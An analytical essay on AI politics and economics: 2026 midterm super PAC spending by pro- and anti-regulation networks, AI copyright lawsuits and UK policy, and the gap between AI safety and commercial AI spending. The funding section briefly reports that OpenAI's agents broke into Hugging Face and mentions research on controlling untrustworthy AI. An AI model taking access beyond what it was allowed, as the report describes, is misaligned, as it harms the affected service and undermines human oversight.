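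Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, which together were probably less than half of the group's money. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) came out at the end of June, before the second gift. That gift must have taken the total past $100 million, so Anthropic's share was below 40%. Scripps News put it at half, probably by comparing both gifts with the June total. But the $80 million is the group's own figure, and most of the other donors are anonymous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to one of the super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

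### A strategy from the crypto industry

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races in 2024. They spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California, and $40 million helping a Republican unseat Sherrod Brown, a crypto sceptic who led the Senate Banking Committee. They also supported friendly candidates in both parties. Andreessen and Horowitz are among Fairshake's biggest donors, and one strategist works for both groups.

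A few expensive attacks can influence many legislators. A senator who sees a colleague lose after a $40 million campaign may decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and the super PAC then gets what it wants without spending anything on that senator. Doug Calidas, of the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that members of both parties feared the AI industry would repeat Fairshake's success. This effect would not show up in a count of advertisements or election victories.

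Fairshake's advertisements covered whatever was likely to move voters, which was seldom crypto, and the AI networks took the same approach. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Leading the Future's money paid for one that praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior" and another that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA". Public First's super PACs also supported or criticised President Trump depending on the audience. Many of the advertisements on both sides never mentioned AI.

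### How much each network spent

Of the two totals in the Bloomberg report, Leading the Future's is easier to check because the group is a super PAC and has to report its spending. Koltai found about $52 million in its filings, close to Bloomberg's $54 million. Only some of this paid for advertising about candidates for Congress. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays TechCrunch, gives $27.4 million for the primaries, and HR NEWS (2026) gives $7.4 million for the general election up to 26 October. The rest of Bloomberg's total, about $19 million, probably went on late advertising, state races and running costs. Some of the money is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an Intercept finding that the group routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks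 disclosure rules.

Public First's $63 million is its own count. The filings Koltai examined show that Public First Action gave its three super PACs only about $24 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counted $50.7 million from both networks in the primaries. Subtracting Leading the Future's $27.4 million leaves about $23 million for Public First, close to the figure in the filings. Public First Action may have spent the rest itself or given it to other committees, as it did with the $3 million that went to one supporting Scott Wiener, the California legislator who wrote SB 1047. But it does not have to publish that spending. Leading the Future spent more according to the public filings, and the safety side is ahead only by its own figures.

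The comparison also leaves out Meta, which planned to put $65 million into super PACs for state elections. Gold reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025) that one of these super PACs aims partly to counter state AI regulation. If Meta spent at least a quarter of the $65 million to counter such regulation, the opponents of stricter rules outspent Public First by any count.

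Estimates of what Leading the Future raised differ too, mainly because the group counted money that had been promised but not yet given. In February it said it had raised more than $125 million, but its filings for 2025 showed $50.1 million, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). By November, the total in its filings had reached $125 million. Reuters reported that $50 million came from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, while the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) put their share at $100 million. The higher figure fits the November total, since the Brockmans gave the other $25 million.

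### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, while Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. Leading the Future's higher win rate mostly reflects its choice of candidates. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and eight who each have a 30% chance should expect about 41 winners even if its money makes no difference.

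Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats. Only 31% of its general-election spending up to 26 October went to races that an independent ratings site considered competitive. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, citing WIRED.

A primary in a safe seat often decides who wins the seat, so money spent there can matter more than the seat's rating suggests. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that the group's candidates won all three of its early Republican primaries, in seats where the winner was almost certain to reach Congress. But many of the group's primary candidates were likely to win anyway. In Louisiana and Oklahoma, it backed Senate candidates who were already front-runners and had Trump's support, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score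 major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*.

A donor can have good reason to support a candidate who would win anyway, because a grateful member of Congress may take the donor's calls. Leading the Future's candidates included Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the proposed freeze on state AI laws. Finding out whether the money won any seats would require comparing each candidate's result with the chance forecasters gave them beforehand.

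### The New York primary

Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, ran in 2026 for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. The district votes so heavily for Democrats that their June primary would effectively decide the seat. Leading the Future made him its first target. Its ads attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration enforcement agency. Bores replied that he had left because of the company's work for the agency, and pointed out that one of Palantir's founders had donated to Leading the Future.

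Public First spent heavily in defence of Bores. All the published counts show more AI money for him than against him, although they differ in what they include.

| Count | For Bores | Against Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Totals from federal filings, in HR NEWS | $13.2 million | $8.2 million |
| Bloomberg's report, in NDTV Profit | $15 million | $8 million |
| Fortune | $19 million | $8 million |

The first row matches Sledge's count of $21.3 million from the two networks together. Fortune (2026) counted other super PACs that supported Bores because of AI safety. One of these, Dream NYC, had a single donor in 2025, an Anthropic researcher who gave $50,000.

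Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, by 35% to 39% with most of the vote counted. The table makes Bores's side look richer because it leaves out a super PAC, backed by the city's former mayor Michael Bloomberg, that spent $10 million to help Lasher. Including it, outside groups spent about $18 million to help Lasher or hurt Bores, roughly as much as the $15 million Bores's supporters spent for him. In the contest model described earlier, raising the opposing spending from $8 million to $18 million lowers Bores's chance of winning from 65% to 45%. Lasher also had the support of the governor and of the retiring congressman.

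Nobody can tell how much the attacks hurt Bores. Many observers thought they helped him, because he could campaign as the AI industry's enemy. They also helped Public First Action raise money; the group said it took in $20 million in the ten days around the vote. A legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill could conclude from the race that the industry may spend $8 million against them, but also that somebody else may spend $15 million defending them. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either company.

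The race also cost Leading the Future a donation. Brockman had promised it a second $25 million but backed out by September, calling the super PAC a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). Semafor reported on leaked messages in which OpenAI staff warned that his political giving was hurting the company's reputation and could drive skilled people to Anthropic, according to the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026). OpenAI has always described the Brockmans' donations as personal. In October another donor, the investor Ron Conway, said through a spokesperson that he would not give to Leading the Future again.

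### The November results

By late October, only 5% of both networks' combined direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge attributes this to the public's growing dislike of AI and data centres. Leading the Future's explanation was that money has more effect in primaries, where candidates are less well known and still forming their views on AI.

*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Leading the Future and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. This was Leading the Future's largest late bet, but she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Sherrod Brown, whom Fairshake had helped unseat two years earlier, won back a Senate seat in Ohio. The winning candidates backed by Public First included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, one of the architects of Colorado's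 2024 AI law.

These results are weak evidence about the effect of AI money, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. Several Republicans whom Public First supported also lost. But the polls show that voters had become hostile to AI. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 76% in the same poll would oppose a new data centre in their community. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy still ranked higher among voters' concerns.

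Much of this hostility has little to do with the risk of an AI catastrophe. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, of whom 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When asked to explain their views, 28% mentioned the environment and 13% a broad distrust of AI or its companies. We would expect this pattern from Olson's theory. A data centre can bring noise and higher bills to one town, where each resident has a noticeable stake and can easily find the others, while the danger from advanced AI is spread over everyone.

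People who opposed data centres were also more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. The issue may have won votes for Democrats, but some people may instead have adopted their preferred party's view of data centres.

### What Anthropic stands to gain

Anthropic sells the same kind of product as the companies it wants the government to regulate, and strict rules could delay its own models too. Its position therefore differs from that of DuPont, which had a replacement to sell, and State Farm, which was paying for the harm.

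Like Philip Morris, it could still profit from rules that cost its rivals more. Gadget Review's *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms* calls the contest between the two networks "less an ideological split than corporate positioning". HR NEWS also points out that both sides have obvious commercial stakes.

Anthropic (2026) denied this when it announced the first gift. It wrote that its policies were not for its own benefit and would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. It also said they were not an attempt to hold back smaller developers, because transparency rules should apply only to the most powerful models. By July, Anthropic (2026) was also asking for outside evaluation, civil penalties and, ultimately, a way for governments to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. A company that wanted only an easy advantage would be unlikely to ask for a power that the government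 could use against its own next model. But asking carries little risk while Congress is unlikely to agree, so continued support for such a law when it was about to pass would be stronger evidence.

Individual donations are better evidence of conviction. Anthropic employees gave Bores's campaign $168,500, and staff at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave to Public First's super PAC. Commercial advantage can't explain the gifts from OpenAI and Google staff, who were helping to fund a rival's side. Nor does it explain the smaller gifts from Anthropic staff well, since by Olson's reasoning an employee who owns a small part of the company has almost nothing to gain financially from spending a few thousand dollars on an election.

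Reputation is a third possible motive. Anthropic has set itself apart from other developers by supporting tougher rules, and the leaked OpenAI messages suggest this helps it recruit. A company that donates for the sake of its reputation benefits from being on the popular side whether or not the law passes. It therefore has less reason to care about the details of the law, and may lose interest if the public does.

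The gifts total $40 million, less than 0.003% of the highest valuation Anthropic was seeking in 2026. Any of these motives would be enough to justify such a small expense, so we can't infer the motive from the size of the gifts. Different people in the company may also have had different motives.

Anthropic says its gifts to Public First Action cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate. The network could have followed this restriction and still spent $63 million on the elections, because it had raised at least $60 million from other donors. But gifts that pay for public education also help the election campaign indirectly, because they free other donors' money for the elections.

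### Public First and the public

Public opinion supports Public First on regulation in general, but its donors choose which rules to fight for. In February, Anthropic listed four priorities: transparency, a federal framework that does not weaken state protections, controls on chip exports, and action against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Data centres, which worried many voters in November and which Anthropic needs for its own models, were not among them. Bloomberg's report describes both networks as "unabashed promoters of AI", and no large super PAC represents voters who want less AI altogether.

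The public also can't prevent a donor from leaving. One side lost $25 million when Brockman withdrew over a dispute inside a single company, and Anthropic could withdraw just as quickly, perhaps under pressure from shareholders once it goes public. Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation super PAC that started in June, has a different mix of supporters, including union members, AI safety researchers and progressives (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). But it is much smaller, and its largest reported campaigns cost little more than $1 million each.

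### From seats to laws

Elected candidates do not always vote as their backers hoped. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship and came out in favour of state AI regulation. Public First had also advertised for him, citing his apparent opposition to preemption. Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat whose advertisement promoted him as a fighter against MAGA, was one of Leading the Future's top beneficiaries, but he has called for federal guardrails on AI. Advertisements that do not mention AI do not commit a candidate to a position on it.

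Even reliable supporters are only a small part of Congress. Wiener and Rutinel will be two of 435 House members, and Public First's ten winners would have less than 2% of the votes in Congress even if they all voted together. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, responded to the results by pointing out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". His group can lose many elections and still block a bill. But the status-quo advantage also protects the state laws that Leading the Future wants Congress to override, because preemption would need 60 votes too.

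## AI and copyright: a dispute with an industry on each side

Few businesses have opposed AI companies over safety rules, but several industries oppose them over copyright. Record labels, publishers and film studios sell permission to use creative work, and they lose income if AI developers can train models on that work for free. The dispute involves the same developers and most of the same governments as the debate over AI safety laws, so it gives some idea of how much difference it makes in AI policy when the opponents also have money at stake.

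### The legal question

To train a model, a developer copies vast numbers of texts, images or recordings, and the model learns statistical patterns from them. Copyright lets the owner of a work control who copies it, but it doesn't cover the facts in the work or its general style. The dispute is over whether training fits one of the exceptions to copyright.

Fair use, the American exception to copyright, depends on four factors: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work copied, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Developers say a model learns from a book much as a reader does and then produces something new. Rights holders say the results compete with their work and that developers could have bought licences.

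Britain has no general fair-use rule. Its copyright exception for text and data mining (using software to analyse large amounts of material) covers only non-commercial research. EU law also allows commercial mining unless the copyright owner opts out.

### Why rights holders were already organised

Songwriters and authors organised long before AI, because collecting societies could get them paid. A songwriter can't collect a few pence from every café and radio station that plays a song, so a society does it for all its members and passes on the money. PRS for Music does this for British songwriters, and the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) does something similar for writers. Olson's theory might predict that such large groups, whose members mostly have little at stake in any one policy, would not organise without a selective incentive like this payment. Once a society exists,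 it can lobby with staff it already employs. ALCS's *Dame Caroline Dinenage MP* (2026), an interview with the chair of the House of Commons culture committee, is a small example of the access this brings.

The larger companies had trade bodies, and lawyers with decades of experience in piracy cases. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record labels, spent $1.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2023, according to Axios (2023). Its filing listed the use of AI for creative works among the subjects. Anthropic, which first registered to lobby that year, spent at least $50,000 in the same quarter, while Meta spent $5.1 million and Google $3 million.

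The RIAA's figure is three years old and covers every issue it lobbied on, so it is a poor measure of the balance of spending on AI today. Anthropic's spending alone has since exceeded that figure. But it shows that the labels had an established lobby when the newer AI companies were just starting theirs.

### Britain's proposed exception

In December 2024 the UK government proposed, as its preferred option, to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Musicians including Elton John and Dua Lipa objected publicly, and the creative industries organised a large response to the consultation. Of the 10,112 people and organisations that responded through the online survey, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case and 3% supported the government's plan, according to News Anyway's *Cambridge report finds UK creatives want AI firms forced to disclose training*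 (2026).

These percentages reflect organised campaigning more than public opinion. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that many responses repeated or built on templates that interested groups had circulated.

The dispute reached Parliament in 2025 in debates on the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about other uses of data. The House of Lords tried to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The government defeated this, but to get the bill passed it promised a report within nine months, as Mondaq's *Unfinished Works* recounts. In that report, on 18 March 2026, the government said it no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out.

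The plan faced obstacles besides lobbying. Some technology companies disliked it too, because they expected so many owners to opt out that Britain would end up stricter than other countries. According to Mondaq's *Where Are We On Copyright And AI In The UK?*, the biggest obstacle was practical, since nobody had a reliable technical way to record and enforce an opt-out.

Rights holders succeeded when they defended existing law and failed when they sought a new disclosure rule. Baumgartner and colleagues found the same pattern among well-funded groups in Washington. The law rights holders defended also has limited reach. The government concluded that training in Britain without permission would probably infringe copyright at several stages, but the major developers mostly train elsewhere, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit* (2026). The picture agency Getty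 Images argued in the High Court that importing a model trained abroad infringes British copyright, and lost to Stability AI, which makes image generators. Getty has appealed that ruling, and Lewis Silkin does not expect a decision until 2027.

Policy has moved little since March. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, had set out no clear position on copyright and AI by late October, when he convened a summit in Manchester to discuss licensing principles. In a letter to the minister for creative industries that month, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), Dinenage asked which department was responsible for the subject. Technology companies were still lobbying for an exception in December, according to Clementine Collett, who wrote the Cambridge report that News Anyway describes, and the government has not ruled one out.

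### The American lawsuits

Three authors, led by the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude models on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of more than seven million pirated books was not. Anthropic settled that August, before a trial on damages, and agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and owners had claimed about 91% of them, according to AP (2026).

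A pirated copy may have cost an author one sale, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. But American copyright law usually allows the owner of a registered work at least $750 for an infringement, and up to $150,000 if it was wilful, without having to prove any loss. For 482,000 books, that is between $362 million and $72 billion. Press reports put the possible damages at hundreds of billions, which must assume many more books. These fixed sums, and the ability to combine claims in a class action, gave law firms a reason to take the case, as pooled claims had in the litigation against cigarette companies. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* reports that the authors' lawyers asked for $187.5 million in fees and received a little over $101 million.

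However, Anthropic paid for pirating books, not for training on them. Thubron explains in *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* that Alsup also approved buying printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages. If Anthropic had acquired every book that way, the authors would probably have received at most their share of one sale per book. The settlement is therefore better evidence of the strength of old piracy law than of rights holders' power to restrict AI.

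Whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use remains unsettled. In a 2025 case against Meta, another judge found fair use on the evidence he had, but warned that a flood of AI-generated work could harm the market enough to change the answer. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for the copyright owner in what appears to be the first appellate decision on AI training. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had used summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a competing search tool. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) points out that ROSS's tool did not generate text and the court expressly distinguished it from systems that do.

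In that ruling, the court counted harm to a *potential* market for licensing material as training data, which could still help publishers a great deal. Each licence a publisher sells is evidence that such a market exists, so it strengthens the next lawsuit, and stronger lawsuits make developers more willing to buy licences. The argument is somewhat circular, because developers will mostly pay for licences only if they think the law may require it.

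Consolidated cases against OpenAI and Microsoft may come closer to settling the matter. The Justice Department has told the court that training can be fair use, and CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026) argues the same. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs and other works. That is roughly the total they would receive at the maximum damages of $150,000 per work.

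### Voices and faces

Copyright protects a recording of a singer but not the singer's voice. In March 2024, Tennessee, where much of the American music industry is based, added voice to its existing protection for a person's name and image. The new law, the ELVIS Act, also lets record labels sue on behalf of artists under exclusive contract. Both houses of the legislature passed it without a dissenting vote.

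A federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would give everyone a right over realistic digital copies of their voice or appearance. Its sponsors introduced it in 2024 and a revised version in May 2026. Music Times' *U.S. Revives 'No Fakes Act' as AI Voice and Face Cloning Expands* (2026) lists the three largest record companies, Disney, YouTube and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA among its supporters. Radio Ink's *Senate Panel Advances NO FAKES Act to Protect On-Air Voices* (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June, although three Republican senators raised free-speech concerns. The bill then had to pass the full Senate and the House.

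Some AI developers also support the bill, probably because it would cost them little. Few depend on selling unauthorised copies of celebrities, and the bill limits the liability of websites that remove such copies quickly. Smaller developers are more worried, because large companies already employ the lawyers and moderators needed to comply.

Britain has no such law. The government planned a consultation on digital replicas for summer 2026 but missed that date. After more than two dozen performers signed an open letter, the culture ministry promised to begin the consultation before the end of the year, according to a Slovenian news report, *Zvezdniki pozivajo k ukrepom proti globokim ponaredkom, ustvarjenim z UI*.

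### What each side obtained

The table compares the main results for rights holders and safety advocates between 2024 and late 2026.

| | Rights holders | Safety advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals blocked | UK exception with an opt-out, at least for now | Federal preemption of state AI laws |
| New duties on developers | Summaries of training data in the EU | Safety plans and incident reports in California and New York, audits in Illinois, risk assessments in the EU |
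| Proposals lost | UK disclosure duty | California's SB 1047 |
| Money from developers | $1.5 billion from one settlement, plus licence fees | Voluntary gifts, such as Anthropic's $40 million to Public First Action |

Rights holders have a commercial stake in opposing AI companies, but that has not been enough to win them more new laws than safety advocates, whose laws are mostly weak. Neither group has won a new law in Britain. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but the party soon abandoned the pledge, according to Hansen's *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*. In September 2026 the AI minister, Narayan (2026), would say only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Burnham has since set up a cabinet committee on AI and proposed an international agreement on safety, according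 to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, so safety now has more of the prime minister's attention than copyright.

The large difference is in money, and rights holders got most of theirs through the courts. An author could find her book on a list of pirated files and claim a fixed sum under existing law. Nobody can sue over an AI disaster that has not happened, and if one does happen, the damage could exceed what any developer can pay.

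Voice and likeness laws help separate the effect of a financial stake from the effect of a legal right. Record labels and studios also have money at stake there, but American performers have no federal right to rely on and British performers have no direct protection. The results so far are a few state laws, a bill approved in committee and a late consultation, which looks more like the record on AI safety than the Anthropic settlement. This suggests that the existing right mattered at least as much as the business stake. But the two are still hard to separate, since publishers can sell licences only because copyright law gives them that right.

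Rights holders' demands are also easier for a developer to satisfy than safety advocates' are. A developer can pay a publisher and carry on as before, whereas a safety rule might stop it from releasing a model. The $1.5 billion settlement was about 0.1% of the highest valuation Anthropic was seeking in 2026. A publisher with steady AI licensing income has a reason to want AI companies to prosper, much as the American states gained a financial interest in cigarette sales.

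### Creators and readers without a seat

The people who create the work do not always share in the payments. The Anthropic settlement covered only registered titles, so an author whose publisher had never registered a book with the US Copyright Office got nothing for it (HotHardware, *Judge Approves Historic $1.5 Billion Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement*). Authors and publishers split the money for books that qualified.

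Licensing deals raise the same problem. A few British publishers reportedly earn millions from AI companies without letting authors opt out, and some writers found only vague or anonymous entries on their royalty statements. Bloomsbury is reportedly offering better terms, with a 20% royalty for writers who choose to take part. In an earlier survey by Collett, 59% of British novelists said they knew that developers had trained AI on their work without permission or payment. The government decided in March not to intervene in the licensing market, although some respondents to its consultation had asked for fairer terms between large organisations and individuals.

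People who wrote the blog posts, reviews and forum answers in the training data are even less likely to be paid. Most never registered their work, and no collecting society represents them.

Readers benefit both from cheap, capable AI tools and from writers being able to earn a living from new books. No sizeable organisation lobbies for both. AI companies defend the first interest and publishers the second, but only as far as is profitable for them. The UK government acknowledged a related gap in its consultation, saying that the researchers, museums and other AI users who replied may not have reflected all the sectors that use AI.

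## Spending on AI safety compared with spending on commercial AI

Unlike copyright owners, who can bill AI companies for using their work, people who make AI less dangerous have nobody to bill, because everyone benefits whether or not they pay. Their funding comes from AI companies, governments and charities. It is very small compared with what the companies spend on building and selling AI, though the size of the gap depends on what one counts.

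### Safety work that pays for itself

AI developers pay for a good deal of safety work because it helps them sell their products. A law firm will drop a model that invents court cases, and a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice brings lawsuits and bad headlines. Some safety research has been very profitable. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as research on getting AI to do what people want, and it later helped make ChatGPT a success.

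Developers have much less reason to pay for work whose benefits they cannot keep to themselves. Once a company publishes a way to detect that a model is hiding its aims, every rival can use it, and the same is true of shared tests for dangerous abilities. An independent investigation of an accident may help everyone except the company that had it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $200 million research programme would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.01 percentage points. That is worth $1 billion to the world. A $1 trillion company that the disaster would destroy can lose only its own value, so the programme is worth $100 million to it, half of what the programme costs. Five such companies would gain $500 million between them, so all five would come out ahead if they split the bill. They are what Olson called an intermediate group. AI companies have cooperated in this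 way on a small scale. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with some charities, started a joint AI Safety Fund with just over $10 million.

The burden of slowing down for safety is harder for companies to share. The Stanford economist Charles Jones described their position to Gilson (2026) as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each acts in its own interest and all end up worse off. Each company expects the others to carry on if it slows down, and it may also believe that it is more careful than they are, so it keeps racing.

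### What developers spend on their own safety teams

The large developers do not publish comparable safety budgets. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner holds about 300 passengers. If each of them costs an employer $1 million a year, which is only a guess, the total is $300 million. That is about 0.7% of the $45 billion in cash that OpenAI alone was on track to burn in 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

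The estimate leaves out computing, which may cost more than the staff. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team doing this research less than a year later, and people who knew the team's work told reporters that the team never received the promised share. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that gives an assumed 5% of its computing to safety research, 50% to making its AI more capable and 45% to customers.

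Even a developer that wanted to publish an honest figure for its safety spending would have trouble deciding what to include. Gan points out that legitimate safety research can make a model more capable, and that it is hard to tell safety research from capabilities research from outside. A developer that counted all its reliability work as safety research would appear to spend generously on safety.

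### Charities and governments

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has paid for much of the AI safety work done outside companies. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than the couple's foundation. It was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith 2026).

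AI safety gets only part of this, because Coefficient also funds global health, farm animal welfare and other causes. In July 2026 it raised its 2026 allocation for charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to $1 billion. That leaves about $1 billion for everything else, including AI safety.

In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside group to investigate. Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He has an interest in saying so, but it is hard to think of a company that would have paid for it years before anyone needed it.

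Governments spend less on AI safety than their interest in it might suggest. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems act as people intend. The fund had raised more than £27 million by February 2026, according to CreatiAI (2026). Business Today (2026) reported that OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total.

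### The OpenAI Foundation's promises and payments

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is by far the richest organisation to have promised money for AI safety. Its latest tax filing valued its holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity has, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It had begun the year with about $14 million. The foundation can spend almost none of its holdings immediately, because about $140.2 billion is its stake in OpenAI and $26.8 billion is rights to more shares.

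The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, less than 0.03% of those holdings. Nearly all of it, $40.5 million, went to 208 community organisations, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. AI safety could therefore have received at most about $500,000 that year. The foundation gave more for AI safety in 2024, although its grants totalled only $7.6 million. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that these included $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for research at the University of California, Berkeley.

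The OpenAI Foundation has promised much larger sums. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", with no deadline, and in March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion over the next year, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the tax filing.

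Most of the grants it has described are for other things:

| Programme | Amount announced in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Life sciences, first grants | $100 million |
| Public data for health research | More than $125 million |
| Community nonprofits | $50 million |
| AI resilience | More than $130 million |

The first figure comes from Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, the second from Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026), and the third from the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The last figure comes from Blockchain News, a less reliable source. If it is right, resilience accounts for about 13% of the $1 billion. Resilience includes cybersecurity, protecting young people and preparing for natural epidemics as well as the safety of AI models, so AI safety work in the sense used here gets an even smaller share.

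American law generally requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so the rule does not apply to it. If it did, the foundation would have to spend about $8.4 billion a year, which is 5% of $167 billion. It would have difficulty raising that much cash while OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded. Its priorities may also change. Paul Christiano joined its board in September 2026, according to the foundation. He is an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings.

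### How the ratio depends on the definition

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly on data centres and their chips. American private investment in AI companies was $109 billion in 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index, and has grown since. The table compares these figures and OpenAI's cash burn with two counts of safety spending.

The narrow count, about $72 million, includes only Redwood's grant and the Alignment Project. The generous count, about $1.5 billion, includes everything Coefficient was likely to spend in 2026 apart from the GiveWell money, all of the OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants, the Alignment Project, and the guess of $300 million for developers' own teams. It also includes a year's spending on a new programme at the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity.

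| Commercial spending | Compared with the narrow count | Compared with the generous count |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies' capital projects, $400 billion | 5,600 to 1 | 270 to 1 |
| US private AI investment, $109 billion | 1,500 to 1 | 73 to 1 |
| OpenAI's cash burn, $45 billion | 630 to 1 | 30 to 1 |

The years do not match exactly, and some of the safety money covers several years, but correcting for this would not change the comparison much. The narrow count is certainly too low, because it leaves out most grants and all the work inside companies. The generous count probably includes several hundred million dollars for causes other than AI safety, such as chicken welfare and vaccines. The top left of the table gives a very large ratio, while comparing only research spending within a developer gives a much smaller one, 10 to 1 on Gan's assumed shares.

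Data-centre spending is a poor measure of spending on research into more powerful AI. Cloud companies build data centres largely to serve customers, including many who use no AI, and the buildings last for decades. Safety researchers also use the same chips. Developers differ from cloud companies, since at least 73% of one developer's computing costs were for something other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts, which Gan cites. Adding the rows together could count the same dollar more than once, because investors fund a developer, which rents computing from a cloud company, which uses the rent to pay for its data centre.

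### Jones's estimate of the right amount

A large ratio of commercial to safety spending does not by itself mean that safety spending is too low. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) tried to estimate the right amount from what people already pay to avoid other risks of death.

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This roughly means that people will pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person (about $85,000). If the danger comes within 10 to 20 years, each person should be willing to pay $5,000 to $10,000 a year to remove it completely.

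Jones compares this with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. He admits the comparison has limits and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

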